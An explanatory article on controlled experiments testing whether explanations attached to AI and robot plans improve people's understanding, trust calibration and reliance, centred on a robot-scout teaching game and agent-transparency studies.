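# Testing whether explanations of an AI system's plans improve trust and understanding

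## The question and the terms needed to test it

An AI system that makes plans for people can show them only the plan, or it can add reasons, costs, forecasts or its current goals. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human-computer interaction run controlled experiments to test how these additions affect the people who read them.

For example, a robot might search a flooded office building while a person outside directs it. At each junction the robot proposes a route, and the person accepts or rejects it. The simplest display shows only the route as a line on a map. A second display adds one sentence explaining that this is the fastest way to the far stairwell. A third also shows that the route leaves four rooms unsearched and uses a fifth of the battery, and that the robot currently ranks speed above searching rooms. The robot, building and route are the same in all three cases.

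The test has to compare groups, because a person who saw the fullest display does not know how the work would have gone without the reasons, and asking that person whether they were useful would not settle much. The comparison should show what people who see one reason do differently from people who see only the route, and what adding the costs and priorities changes beyond that. The group that sees only the route is the proposal-only condition, and the other groups' results mean little without it.

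### Four outcomes that can move apart

"Better" can mean several things here. People may judge the robot's internal states more accurately, for instance by naming its top priority. They may trust it more. The human-robot team may search more rooms and hit fewer dead ends. Or people may be more satisfied with what the robot tells them. Designers often hope for all of these, and it is easy to measure one and write as if the others had improved too.

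An invented example shows how trust and understanding can diverge. Suppose two groups each judge ten routes. Seven are passable, and three lead into a corridor closed by a flood, which a careful reader could notice on the map. One group sees only the routes, while the other also sees a true reason for each, usually that the route is fast.

| Average result (invented figures) | Route only | Route with a reason |
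|---|---|---|
| People who name the robot's top priority correctly | 40% | 80% |
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Good routes accepted, out of 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Bad routes accepted, out of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Right decisions, out of 10 | 8 | 7 |

The reasons taught people what the robot was trying to achieve, and people liked them. But a sentence about speed contains no information about the flood, and people who had read it stopped checking the map. A company that measured only satisfaction would have kept the reasons even though they made decisions worse. A display that shows how little weight the robot gives to its battery may have the opposite effect, lowering trust but improving decisions.

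In an experiment on AI-assisted writing, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people answer short questions about an AI system's plan before judging its draft. Some questions asked what the plan assumed, and others asked how the result would change if a key step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced acceptance of faulty output the most, but people rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

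### Plans, goals and explanations

A plan is a sequence of actions that a system proposes to carry out to reach a goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a planning model as a tuple M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩, where F is a set of facts that can be true or false, A the available actions, I the starting state, G the goal and C the cost of each action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, "go from the hall to the stairwell" requires the robot to be in the hall and the door to be open. Afterwards, "in the stairwell" is true and "in the hall" is false. A plan is valid if carrying out its actions in order from I leads to a state that satisfies G. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

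Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text to produce text, usually write their plans as numbered steps in ordinary language. An LLM that can also use tools and act on the steps is called an agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied such agents on errands such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. The agent first wrote the whole plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

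An AI system's internal state is whatever it currently holds that drives its plans, such as its goals, their weights and its beliefs about the world. The weights that a person or a system gives to competing goals form a value function. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, call this a reward function and use "value function" for something else.) Suppose a robot is choosing between a short route, which scores 9 for speed and 2 for rooms searched, and a long route, which scores 4 and 8. If it gives speed 70% of the weight and rooms searched 30%, the short route rates 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 and the long one 5.2, so it proposes the short one. With the weights swapped, the ratings become 4.1 and 6.8, and it proposes the long one.

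To score a participant's guess about those weights, the experimenter needs a ground truth, the known correct answer. If the robot's weights are explicit numbers in a program, the experimenter can read them there. For the quality of a plan, the ground truth may be an expert's verdict or a reference list of the actions that would complete the task.

An explanation is anything shown with a plan from which the person can learn why the system chose it, what it would take to carry out or what is likely to follow. This definition is deliberately broad and covers anything from a single phrase to a page of forecasts. Sreedharan and colleagues give a narrower account, in which a robot plans with its own model and the person has a different model of the robot and what it can do. If the person believes the east door is open but the robot has found it locked, a detour looks foolish even though it is the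 best valid plan. Telling the person about the door removes this difference between the models, and the detour makes sense. On this view, people want explanations when a plan differs from what they expected, whether or not the plan is good.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Experimenters distinguish between trusting a machine and using it, which are much the same in everyday speech. Most follow a definition from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) described trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's proposal, here by accepting the route.

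Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may also distrust a system but have to rely on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people accepted and rejected.

More trust is not always better. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Designers want calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. In the invented example, trust rose from 4.5 to 5.8 although the robot still proposed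 three bad routes in ten, so its performance did not justify the increase.

Under a stricter definition in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust that matches a system's performance is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts the robot because its sentences are well written might happen to have the right level of trust, but would trust it just as much if its errors doubled. The usual test is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes with it. In a simpler test, He and colleagues asked participants after each plan whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome, and counted "yes" to a high-quality plan and "no" to a flawed one as calibrated trust.

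Overreliance is accepting a wrong proposal, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis warn that simple success rates can mislead. If nine routes in ten are good, a person who accepts all ten without looking makes nine right decisions without showing any ability to tell good routes from bad. Raees and Papangelis searched for decision-making studies that measured this ability with objective data, and kept 22 of 729 search results.

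### Assigning people to conditions

Suppose the robot's maker let people switch the reasons on and then compared those who did with those who didn't. Careful people might switch them on more often, and they would probably make better decisions with or without them. Random assignment avoids this bias by letting chance decide who sees which display, so that caution, experience and liking for robots don't differ systematically between the groups. Chance can still produce uneven groups, particularly when they are small, and the statistical analysis has to allow for that.

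In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition and the experimenter compares different people, while in a within-subjects design each participant sees every condition. Ghosh and colleagues used both designs. They split 214 people across four conditions (assumption questions, what-if questions, both, or none) to measure overreliance. Another 12 people thought aloud while working with each kind of question and with none, then compared the conditions in interviews.

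A within-subjects comparison needs fewer people because each person is compared with themselves, so differences in temperament cancel out. It also suits questions about which display people prefer. But what participants learn from one display can affect their answers about the next. If an explanation reveals that the robot ranks speed first, they still know this when the next display shows only a route. Experimenters can vary the order so that the same condition doesn't always benefit, but participants will still remember what they learned. When a study measures what people learn about a system's goals, separate groups are usually the safer choice.

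### Agents that ask for approval

These experiments used to concern mainly robots and specialised decision aids. The question now arises in everyday use of LLM agents, since many of them show a plan and wait for approval before they act. In plan mode, the programming agent Claude Code reads files and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves. Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*, lists the possible replies: approve and let the agent proceed under automated checks, approve but review each edit by hand, or keep planning. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a similar option that lets the user change a research plan before the agent starts.

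The products already differ in how much they explain. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* says that the plans of Junie, another programming agent, include the key decisions and the reasoning behind them. This gives users more to read, and the developers must have judged that worthwhile.

People do seem to judge the plans they are shown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. By default, an automated check has since taken over most approvals of single actions. Users can still choose plan mode, and those who do may steer the work mainly by reviewing the plan. The 39% rejection rate does not show whether users rejected the right plans, since some may only have changed their minds about what they wanted.

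### Why explanations might help, and why they might not

Explanations may help because a robot's behaviour can be consistent with several different priorities or goals. In the example of the short and long routes, the robot proposes the short one whenever speed has more than about 55% of the weight. A person who sees that proposal cannot tell whether speed has slightly more than 55% of the weight or all of it, although the two robots would choose differently if the trade-off were sharper. Sreedharan and colleagues give a similar example of a robot on a grid with three possible destinations, where the early steps of one plan fit all three. Watching for longer does not necessarily help. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw only the proposals of a team of robots got no better at judging the robots' priorities during a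 game. A sentence stating the priorities could resolve the ambiguity early enough for the person to correct them.

The first argument against this is that reading takes attention. A person who has to follow a map, three robots and a clock may have none left for a paragraph of forecasts, and may skip it or neglect the map.

The more troubling objection is that explanations can persuade without informing. Ghosh and colleagues' review of earlier research on decision aids describes how people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and look less closely at the advice. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people can also be satisfied with a misleading explanation if it fits what they hoped to hear. Plans themselves may have this effect. In a study by He and colleagues, some of the 248 participants could edit the agent's plan or step in while the agent carried it out, but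 neither kind of involvement made their trust better calibrated. The team suspects that plausible but faulty plans misled people. The study varied involvement, not explanation, so the result bears on explanations only indirectly. Its agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, though a better model's mistakes may be rarer without being easier to spot.

The overall evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of explanations and other interventions, and they coded the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit or absent in six.

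The two expectations predict different results. If explanations inform people, acceptance should rise for good plans and fall for bad ones. If explanations only persuade, acceptance should rise for both, as in the invented example. An experiment with only good plans couldn't distinguish the two, because acceptance should rise in either case.

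## A complete experiment: three groups guide a team of robot scouts

In 2022 Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants directed three simulated robots, the scouts, in a browser game. One group saw only the scouts' proposals, and two other groups also received explanations, in different amounts. The researchers measured understanding and trust separately. The scouts planned with purpose-built software and produced their explanations from templates, before LLM agents that write their own plans came into use. Their sentences were stiffer than a current agent's, but the weights behind their plans were plain numbers, so the researchers could check every guess about the weights against the exact values.

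### The game

The map is a grid of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts start from a base in the bottom right corner and have to find a safe path to the top left. Nobody knows what a tile contains until a scout comes close to it. On the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious circuits that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks, which count as resources. The goals conflict because, for example, a detour to a gold brick takes time.

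The mission determines how much each goal matters. Before the game, each participant received one of seven value functions at random, each consisting of four percentages that add up to 100%. In four of them a single goal dominates, in two a pair of goals matters equally, and the last gives weight to every goal except resources. Participants could look at their percentages throughout the game, but the scouts had no access to them. The team's overall score is the sum of its results on the four goals, each weighted by its percentage (Gao, 2022, *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*).

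The participant knows what the team should achieve but cannot move the scouts, which have to find out what the participant wants. In each round, each of the three scouts proposes one route and the participant accepts or rejects it, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. If a route is accepted, the scout follows it as far as the terrain allows. If not, the scout makes a new plan using what it has just learned and carries it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one set of proposals per round because a participant who could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up would in effect be controlling the robots remotely.

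Participants could hardly have worked out the best routes themselves. The team estimated that the tree of possible plans for the scouts has a complexity of about 10¹²⁶, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. Participants instead had to judge the routes they were given, and the three groups had different amounts of help in judging them.

### What each group saw

The main analysis covers 135 students from two University of California campuses. Each was randomly assigned to one of three groups of 45.

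The proposal-only group saw the routes drawn on the map, each with a sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." For the brief-explanation group, the sentence added that the route was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The full-explanation group saw the brief sentence and a separate panel, which might state that a scout "wants to save more time" and would give up some exploration and resources to do so. The full explanations also described how the scouts' weights were changing. Because the full explanations added both the scouts' priorities and what they would give up, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

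The wording varied among participants in the same group. After each round, participants rated how satisfied they were with the latest proposals and explanations. The software used these ratings to choose its next templates, and it shortened messages it repeated. A replication would therefore have to copy this method of adapting explanations as well as the sample sentences.

Participants learned the rules from text and videos that showed only their own group's display, and they had to pass a quiz before playing. During the game, after every second set of proposals, they also estimated the scouts' current weights by moving four sliders, whose values always added up to 100%. After every fifth set, they rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to have a harmful outcome. The scouts did not use these answers.

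### How the scouts learn from an answer

The scouts start by giving each goal a weight of 25%. Yuan (2022) points out in *Communicative Learning* that they have no values of their own and act on their current estimate of the participant's values. So a participant who judges "the scouts' values" is judging that estimate.

The scouts simulate how far each candidate plan would advance the four goals and propose the one that rates highest under their current weights. Yuan and colleagues decided against having them propose the routes that would teach them most, because the scouts are usually least sure about those routes, and proposing them could make the team look unreliable. The highest-rated route also gives the participant a clue to the scouts' current weights. For example, if all three scouts ignore suspicious circuits, they probably give bombs little weight.

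The scouts first take the answer literally, assuming that people tend to accept routes that serve their mission. Let w stand for the scouts' four weights and d for the difference that a route makes to the four goals. The scouts find d by comparing the candidate plans that include the route with those that leave it out. They then expect the participant to accept the route with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β w·d))

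where w·d is the sum of the four differences, each multiplied by its weight, and β expresses how consistently people's answers follow their mission. Once the answer arrives, the scouts change their weights to

w + ηβ(a − P)d

where a is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and η sets the size of the step. They add up the changes for the three routes and then adjust the weights so that none is negative and the total is still 100%.

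As an invented example, suppose a route gains 2 points on time, loses 1 on bombs and 1 on exploration, and makes no difference to resources. With a weight of 25% on each goal, these differences cancel out, so w·d is 0 and P is 0.5. If β is 1 and η is 0.1, an acceptance changes the weights to 35% for time, 20% each for bombs and exploration, and 25% for resources. A rejection would have lowered time to 15% and raised bombs and exploration to 30% each. Surprising answers change the weights more. If the scouts had put the probability of acceptance at 90%, an acceptance would have raised the weight on time by only 2 percentage points, but a rejection would have lowered it by 18.

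Next, the scouts consider the answers that the participant could have given and did not. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordering coffee: a person who asks for it warm probably does not want it hot, or they would have asked for hot. The scouts assume that the participant is trying to teach them, understands how they interpret answers literally, and prefers whichever of the eight possible answers would bring their weights closest to the mission. In the formula, the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(−β₂D²), where D is the distance between the true weights and the weights the scouts would hold after that answer, and β₂ expresses how reliably the participant picks helpful answers. The scouts then make an extra change of

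2β₂η²(g − ḡ)

where g is the direction in which the actual answer pushes the weights, and ḡ is the average push of all the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

The derivation in Yuan's dissertation shows why the two changes are added together. The scouts look for the weights that maximise the probability that the answer suits the mission, multiplied by the probability that a helpful teacher would have chosen it over the alternatives. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and each term gives one of the changes. The true weights appear in the extra change only through the probabilities used to compute ḡ. The scouts do not know the true weights, so they substitute the result of their literal interpretation.

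The example has one route, so there are only two possible answers. If β₂ is 5, the extra change after an acceptance raises the weight on time by another 8.5 points, to 43.5%. The scouts make this change on the assumption that a helpful person who cared more about bombs would have rejected the route. This lets them learn from very few answers, but it also increases the effect of a mistaken one. If a participant misreads the map and accepts the wrong route, the scouts still move further in the same direction, because they check the answer against their own first interpretation of it. Participants who understand what a route is for should therefore teach the scouts much more effectively.

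All three groups worked with the same learning method, so any difference in how well the scouts learned would have to come from the participants' answers. The experiment cannot show whether the extra change helped, because no group played without it.

### Scoring a guess with Kendall's rank correlation

To compare two sets of weights, Yuan and colleagues ranked the goals in each and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It counts how many pairs of goals the two rankings put in the same order. Four goals form six pairs, and without ties

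τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Suppose the scouts' weights are 40% for time, 30% for bombs, 20% for exploration and 10% for resources. A participant guesses 30%, 35%, 15% and 20%.

| Pair | Higher in the scouts' weights | Higher in the guess | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and bombs | Time | Bombs | No |
| Time and exploration | Time | Time | Yes |
| Time and resources | Time | Time | Yes |
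| Bombs and exploration | Bombs | Bombs | Yes |
| Bombs and resources | Bombs | Bombs | Yes |
| Exploration and resources | Exploration | Resources | No |

Four pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Each further mistake lowers the score by 0.33, which leaves seven possible scores: 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guesses average 0. The size of the weights does not matter. A guess of 97%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% would score a perfect 1 here although it badly overstates the importance of time. (Other scores would penalise that error.)

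The experiment's many ties complicate this. The two missions with a pair of equally important goals contain at least one tie each. The missions with one dominant goal contain three if the other goals share the remainder equally, as in 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Scouts that correctly put the dominant goal first but gave the other three slightly different weights would get three pairs right, but the other three pairs would have no correct order to match. The simple formula would give these scouts at most 3/6 = 0.5. A common correction, τ-b, divides instead by √((6 − t₁)(6 − t₂)), where t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings, and would give them 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.71.

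The scouts' starting estimate is even harder to score, because its four equal weights make all six pairs ties. The simple formula gives 0, while τ-b is undefined because it divides by zero. If a program broke ties by the order in which it listed the goals, the score would depend on that order.

Yuan and colleagues do not say in the article how they ranked ties, but others could find out from their published data and code. The method matters most for judging how good the scores are. If the less important goals were equal in every mission and the researchers used the simple formula, scouts with four different weights could average at most about 0.55 over the seven missions. A group average of 0.5, which would otherwise look mediocre, would then be close to the best possible result. Comparisons between the groups are safer, because the same seven missions were randomly distributed across all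 three.

### What the scouts learned

Explanations made participants better teachers. The scouts' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the brief-explanation group and 0.5 in the full-explanation group. If there were no ties, the scouts would have put 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 of the six pairs in the right order on average, compared with 3 for random guesses.

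The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game. Yuan and colleagues compared them at four points using an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. F(2,132) was 19.086 at the first point, then 14.202, 11.961 and finally 11.622, with P below 0.001 each time. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had no effect. The last F value implies that the display accounted for about 15% of the variation in how well the scouts had learned the mission. The scouts' scores had levelled off by the first quarter, after about four rounds.

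Scouts in all three groups did better at the end than at the beginning, even without explanations (t(44) = 2.850, P = 0.007). The improvement was much clearer with brief explanations (t(44) = 10.148) and full ones (t(44) = 11.452), both with P below 0.001. The scouts began with equal weights, so these comparisons depend on how the researchers scored ties.

The likely reason is that a sentence about the route tells participants what it is good for, whereas those who see only a blue line have to work that out from the map. A participant who reads that the route is among the fastest can compare that with the mission and reject the route if speed matters little, even without learning how the scouts work.

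Full explanations did not produce significantly better scouts than brief ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Participants may have had no attention left for the extra detail after dealing with three scouts and a map. Or the answers may have been too coarse for the detail to help, because a person may find the best of the eight possible answers in each round with only a limited understanding of the scouts. Letting participants also say why they rejected a route would help to distinguish between these reasons. If the coarse answers were the obstacle, full explanations should then produce better scouts than brief ones.

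Edmonds (2021), in *Learning How and Why*, reports a result in the same direction from an earlier version of the game. In data from 35 participants, the scouts' weights came closer to the mission's when participants saw explanations than when they saw only proposals. The measure was the distance between the two sets of weights instead of a comparison of ranks, so the finding does not seem to depend on Kendall's τ or on how ties are treated.

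Scouts that know the mission should score more points, but Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work, so these results don't show that the teams played better.

### What people learned about the scouts

The other half of the experiment measured how well participants could tell what the scouts had come to believe. The groups differed significantly only from the middle of the game onwards. The table gives the results for participants' slider estimates, which Yuan and colleagues scored against the scouts' actual weights at the time.

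| Comparison | Halfway | Three-quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | F(2,132) = 7.632, P = 0.001 | F(2,132) = 8.339, P < 0.001 | F(2,128) = 10.542, P < 0.001 |
| Full better than proposal-only | t(88) = 4.291, P < 0.001 | t(88) = 4.511, P < 0.001 | t(84) = 5.088, P < 0.001 |
| Full better than brief | t(88) = 2.387, P = 0.019 | t(88) = 2.219, P = 0.030 | t(86) = 2.196, P = 0.031 |
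| Brief better than proposal-only | Not significant | Not significant | t(86) = 2.274, P = 0.026 |

Participants with full explanations judged the scouts most accurately, and their estimates levelled off by the middle of the game, compared with the three-quarter mark for those with brief explanations. Both groups improved between the beginning and the end (t(39) = 2.810, P = 0.007 for full; t(44) = 3.272, P = 0.002 for brief). The proposal-only group did not (t(38) = 0.286, P = 0.776), even though its members had seen about 15 rounds of proposals by then.

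People who received the full explanations made better judgments about the scouts than people who received one-sentence explanations, but they did not teach the scouts significantly better. A designer who only wants the robots to learn the mission could therefore use one-sentence explanations. If the advantage in the table reflects real understanding, there is some reason to add more detail when people need to notice that the robots have misunderstood the mission.

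### Why trust did not differ

Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, though the article gives no test statistic. Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, trust depends on how socially intelligent a robot seems as well as how well it performs, and a short game may not change that impression. Second, participants may have trusted the scouts because they were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the far corner eventually, in which case explanations could add little trust.

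The reason about the safe arrival is easy to test, by letting the scouts fail in some games. It also suggests that participants judged the scouts by whether they arrived, while the mission was about how they got there. By that standard, trust should have differed. Scouts in the proposal-only group had learned much less about what their participants wanted, and on average they deserved less confidence as agents of the mission. If people in that group really did trust them as much as the others did, their trust was not following the scouts' performance. (A non-significant difference cannot show that trust was equal.)

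The two ratings participants gave every five rounds may also be a poor guide to what they would have let the scouts do. In a separate experiment with simulated robot arms and 202 participants, Gao found almost no correlation (r = 0.019) between how far people said they could rely on a robot and how well they relied on it in a shared task.

### Whether the explanations improved understanding

The conclusion that full explanations help people understand the scouts better has several problems. The first is that these explanations displayed information about the scouts' weights, which participants had to estimate. For example, a participant who read that a scout was sacrificing exploration and resources to save time could infer that time ranked above both, and so rank two of the six pairs without looking at any route. The panel also showed how the weights were changing, so some of the advantage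 may come from reading the answer off the screen.

Telling people a robot's priorities is a good way to inform them, and a commander who has just read that the scouts favour speed does know it. But Yuan and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about a shared mental model between people and robots, and such a model should also help people answer questions whose answers aren't on the display. In the earlier version of the game that Edmonds describes, some participants had to predict which goal each scout would pursue next. Asking participants to do this on a new map, with the explanations switched off, would test whether they could use what they had read.

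Time is another possible cause. The full-explanation group played for 32.3 minutes on average, compared with 22.5 for the brief-explanation group and 20.8 for the proposal-only group. All three groups played a similar number of rounds (16.2, 16.4 and 15.4), so a round took about two minutes with full explanations and about 80 seconds with the other displays. Some of the extra time must have been spent reading, but people who spend longer on a round may also study the map longer and think harder about the scouts, regardless of the text's content.

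This weakens the comparison between full and brief explanations much more than the one between brief explanations and none. The brief-explanation group played less than two minutes longer than the proposal-only group, but its scouts learned far more. To separate the effect of time from that of content, an experimenter could give the comparison group a panel of equal length that describes the route's shape and colour but gives no reason for the route. Fixing the length of each round would also help. A designer would still want to know how much time explanations add. In this game, full explanations made the work take about 55% longer than proposals alone.

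The most serious problem is that the groups were estimating different things. The scouts' weights depended on their own participant's answers, so they developed differently in each group. In the explanation groups, the weights moved closer to the mission, which was always on the participant's screen. A participant who ignored the scouts and copied the mission into the sliders would get a score equal to the correlation between the mission and the scouts' weights, which averaged 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If everyone did this, the groups would rank in the order that the experiment found, even though nobody had understood anything about the scouts.

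The results suggest that participants did not all do this. Scouts in the proposal-only group improved during the game, so copied answers should have improved too, but the group's estimates did not. The full-explanation group also scored higher than the brief-explanation group, although its scouts had not learned significantly more. Still, people often assume that a partner has understood them, and a milder form of copying could account for part of the difference between the groups. The scouts' weights may also have been harder to rank in some groups than in others. If poor answers left two goals at 26% and 24%, a participant who judged them equal would have been nearly right but scored no better on that pair than by guessing.

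These difficulties mostly don't affect the finding about teaching. The mission gave the scouts a fixed target, each participant received a randomly assigned mission, and the scouts could not read the explanations. Brief explanations added hardly any time. The evidence that one sentence about a route's purpose improves people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that a longer explanation improves their understanding of the robot.

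### Showing every group the same game

A follow-up experiment could remove the difference in targets by having all groups watch the same recorded games. The experimenters would record several games with different missions and save the scouts' weights after every round. New participants would then watch the same proposals, answers and moves and estimate the weights at the same moments, so the right answers would be the same for every group. Only the explanations would differ between groups. The recordings should include rounds in which the scouts have misunderstood the mission, so that participants who copy the mission as their estimate get a low score, or the mission should stay off the screen. To deal with the displayed answers as well, the experimenters would end the test by showing new proposals without explanations and asking participants what the scouts will do next.

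Edmonds describes a 2019 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which five groups watched videos of a robot opening medicine bottles with safety caps. Four of the groups also saw an explanation, such as the robot's planned steps, the forces in its hand or a text. Participants in all five groups then had to predict the robot's next action from video alone. The group that had seen both the steps and the forces predicted best and reported the highest trust. Because the robot's behaviour did not depend on who was watching, participants' predictions are easier to compare across groups than the scout estimates are.

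People who only watch recordings have less reason to pay attention and cannot improve the scouts, so the experiment no longer measures teaching directly. The experimenters could partly make up for this by asking viewers to accept or reject each recorded proposal before seeing the original participant's answer. Because the scouts' learning rule is a formula, the experimenters could then calculate how far each viewer's answer would have moved the weights towards the mission in that round.

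## Deciding how much explanation to add to a plan

In the scout experiment, the full explanations differed from the brief ones in content, length and reading time. To learn how much explanation is worth adding, experimenters need a clearer scheme for what each group sees. Many have used one from military research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### Three levels of agent transparency

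Agent transparency is the human-factors term for how much a system shows of its goals, reasoning and forecasts. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides it into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered and the trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are. The scheme borrows from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people such as pilots notice what is around them, work out what it means and anticipate what comes next.

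The robot in the flooded office building could present one route at each level like this (the wording is invented):

| Level | Text added to the display | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| Bare proposal | "Take the west corridor to the far stairwell." | 8 |
| 1: goals and actions | "Current goal: reach the far stairwell quickly. Status: in the lobby, battery at 60%." | 22 |
| 2: reasoning | "The west corridor is 40 metres shorter than the east corridor, and its doors are open. It leaves four rooms unsearched, but speed currently has priority." | 48 |
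| 3: forecasts and uncertainty | "Expected arrival: in three minutes, with 40% battery left. Chance of getting through: about 80%. The last water reading is an hour old, so the corridor may have flooded." | 77 |

Level 1 is more than a bare proposal because it states the goal. A person who has read "reach the far stairwell quickly" can name the robot's top priority. If an experiment measures how well people understand a system's goals, its comparison group therefore has to see less than Level 1. Experimenters have often put very little in their lowest level, so the wording on the screen is a better guide than the label to how much participants were told.

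The levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, without the reasoning. Nobody had tested this when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Chen and colleagues also did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since people should trust a system less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

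### An agent that was wrong in three missions out of eight

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked participants to direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first choice, Plan A, and a second choice, Plan B. Participants had to compare the plans' speed, coverage and vehicles. Before each mission, they also received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

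At the lowest level, participants saw plans such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". These were close to bare proposals, although their order showed which of the two the agent rated higher. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed uncertainty, with faded icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

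Bhaskara gives the rates of correct decisions at the two higher levels and how much they differ from the rate at the lowest level. The other figures in this table follow from these.

| | Plan only | Plus reasoning | Plus reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions out of 8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

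People who saw only the plans did barely better than someone who accepted Plan A every time, who would have made five right decisions out of eight. With the reasoning, participants accepted more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones, as expected if explanations inform people rather than merely persuade them. Adding statements of uncertainty helped mainly with bad plans. Correct rejections rose by another 14 percentage points, while the further 2-point rise in correct acceptances was not significant. A remark about fog, for example, gives the reader a specific reason to doubt the plan's speed, and perhaps to look again at the intelligence messages.

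The trust questionnaire had separate scales for how the agent presented information and for its suggestions. Trust in the information did not differ between levels, which the team had expected because the supporting information was always accurate. An LLM's account of its own reasoning may not be. Trust in the suggestions was higher when the agent gave its reasoning and uncertainty than when it gave only the plan, and the middle level did not differ significantly from either. The agent was wrong equally often at every level, so its suggestions were no more trustworthy at the higher levels. The evidence that transparency improved calibration comes from which suggestions participants accepted and rejected.

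Workload and response time did not differ significantly between the levels, even though the higher levels gave people more to read. The reasoning provided may have saved participants about as much time comparing the plans as they spent reading it.

### Separating forecasts from uncertainty

Level 3 combines forecasts, which can make a plan look well thought out, with statements of uncertainty, which draw attention to what might go wrong. The two could therefore have opposite effects. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 45 students in three groups watched a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw the robot's status, another also saw its reasoning, and the third saw both, plus forecasts and uncertainty. Because forecasts and uncertainty were always shown together, the experiment could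 not separate their effects. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw reasoning without forecasts. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they understood the situation.

Selkowitz and colleagues then used a similar robot but added forecasts and uncertainty one at a time. According to Bhaskara, red blocks showed the robot's forecast of how heavily it would use its resources, and half-transparent blocks marked its uncertainty. The simulation paused at obstacles for participants to answer questions about the robot. Participants who saw forecasts answered questions about its reasoning better than those who saw the reasoning alone. They also did better on questions about future outcomes and had higher trust. The display that included uncertainty did not differ significantly from any of the others, including the one with forecasts alone, so the experiment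 cannot show that uncertainty undid the benefit of forecasts, though it is sometimes read that way.

In both robot experiments, the lowest level of explanation showed the robot's status without reasons. The robot acted on its own and participants only monitored it, so they had no proposal to accept or reject. The results are therefore better evidence of how people follow what a machine is doing than of how they judge its plans.

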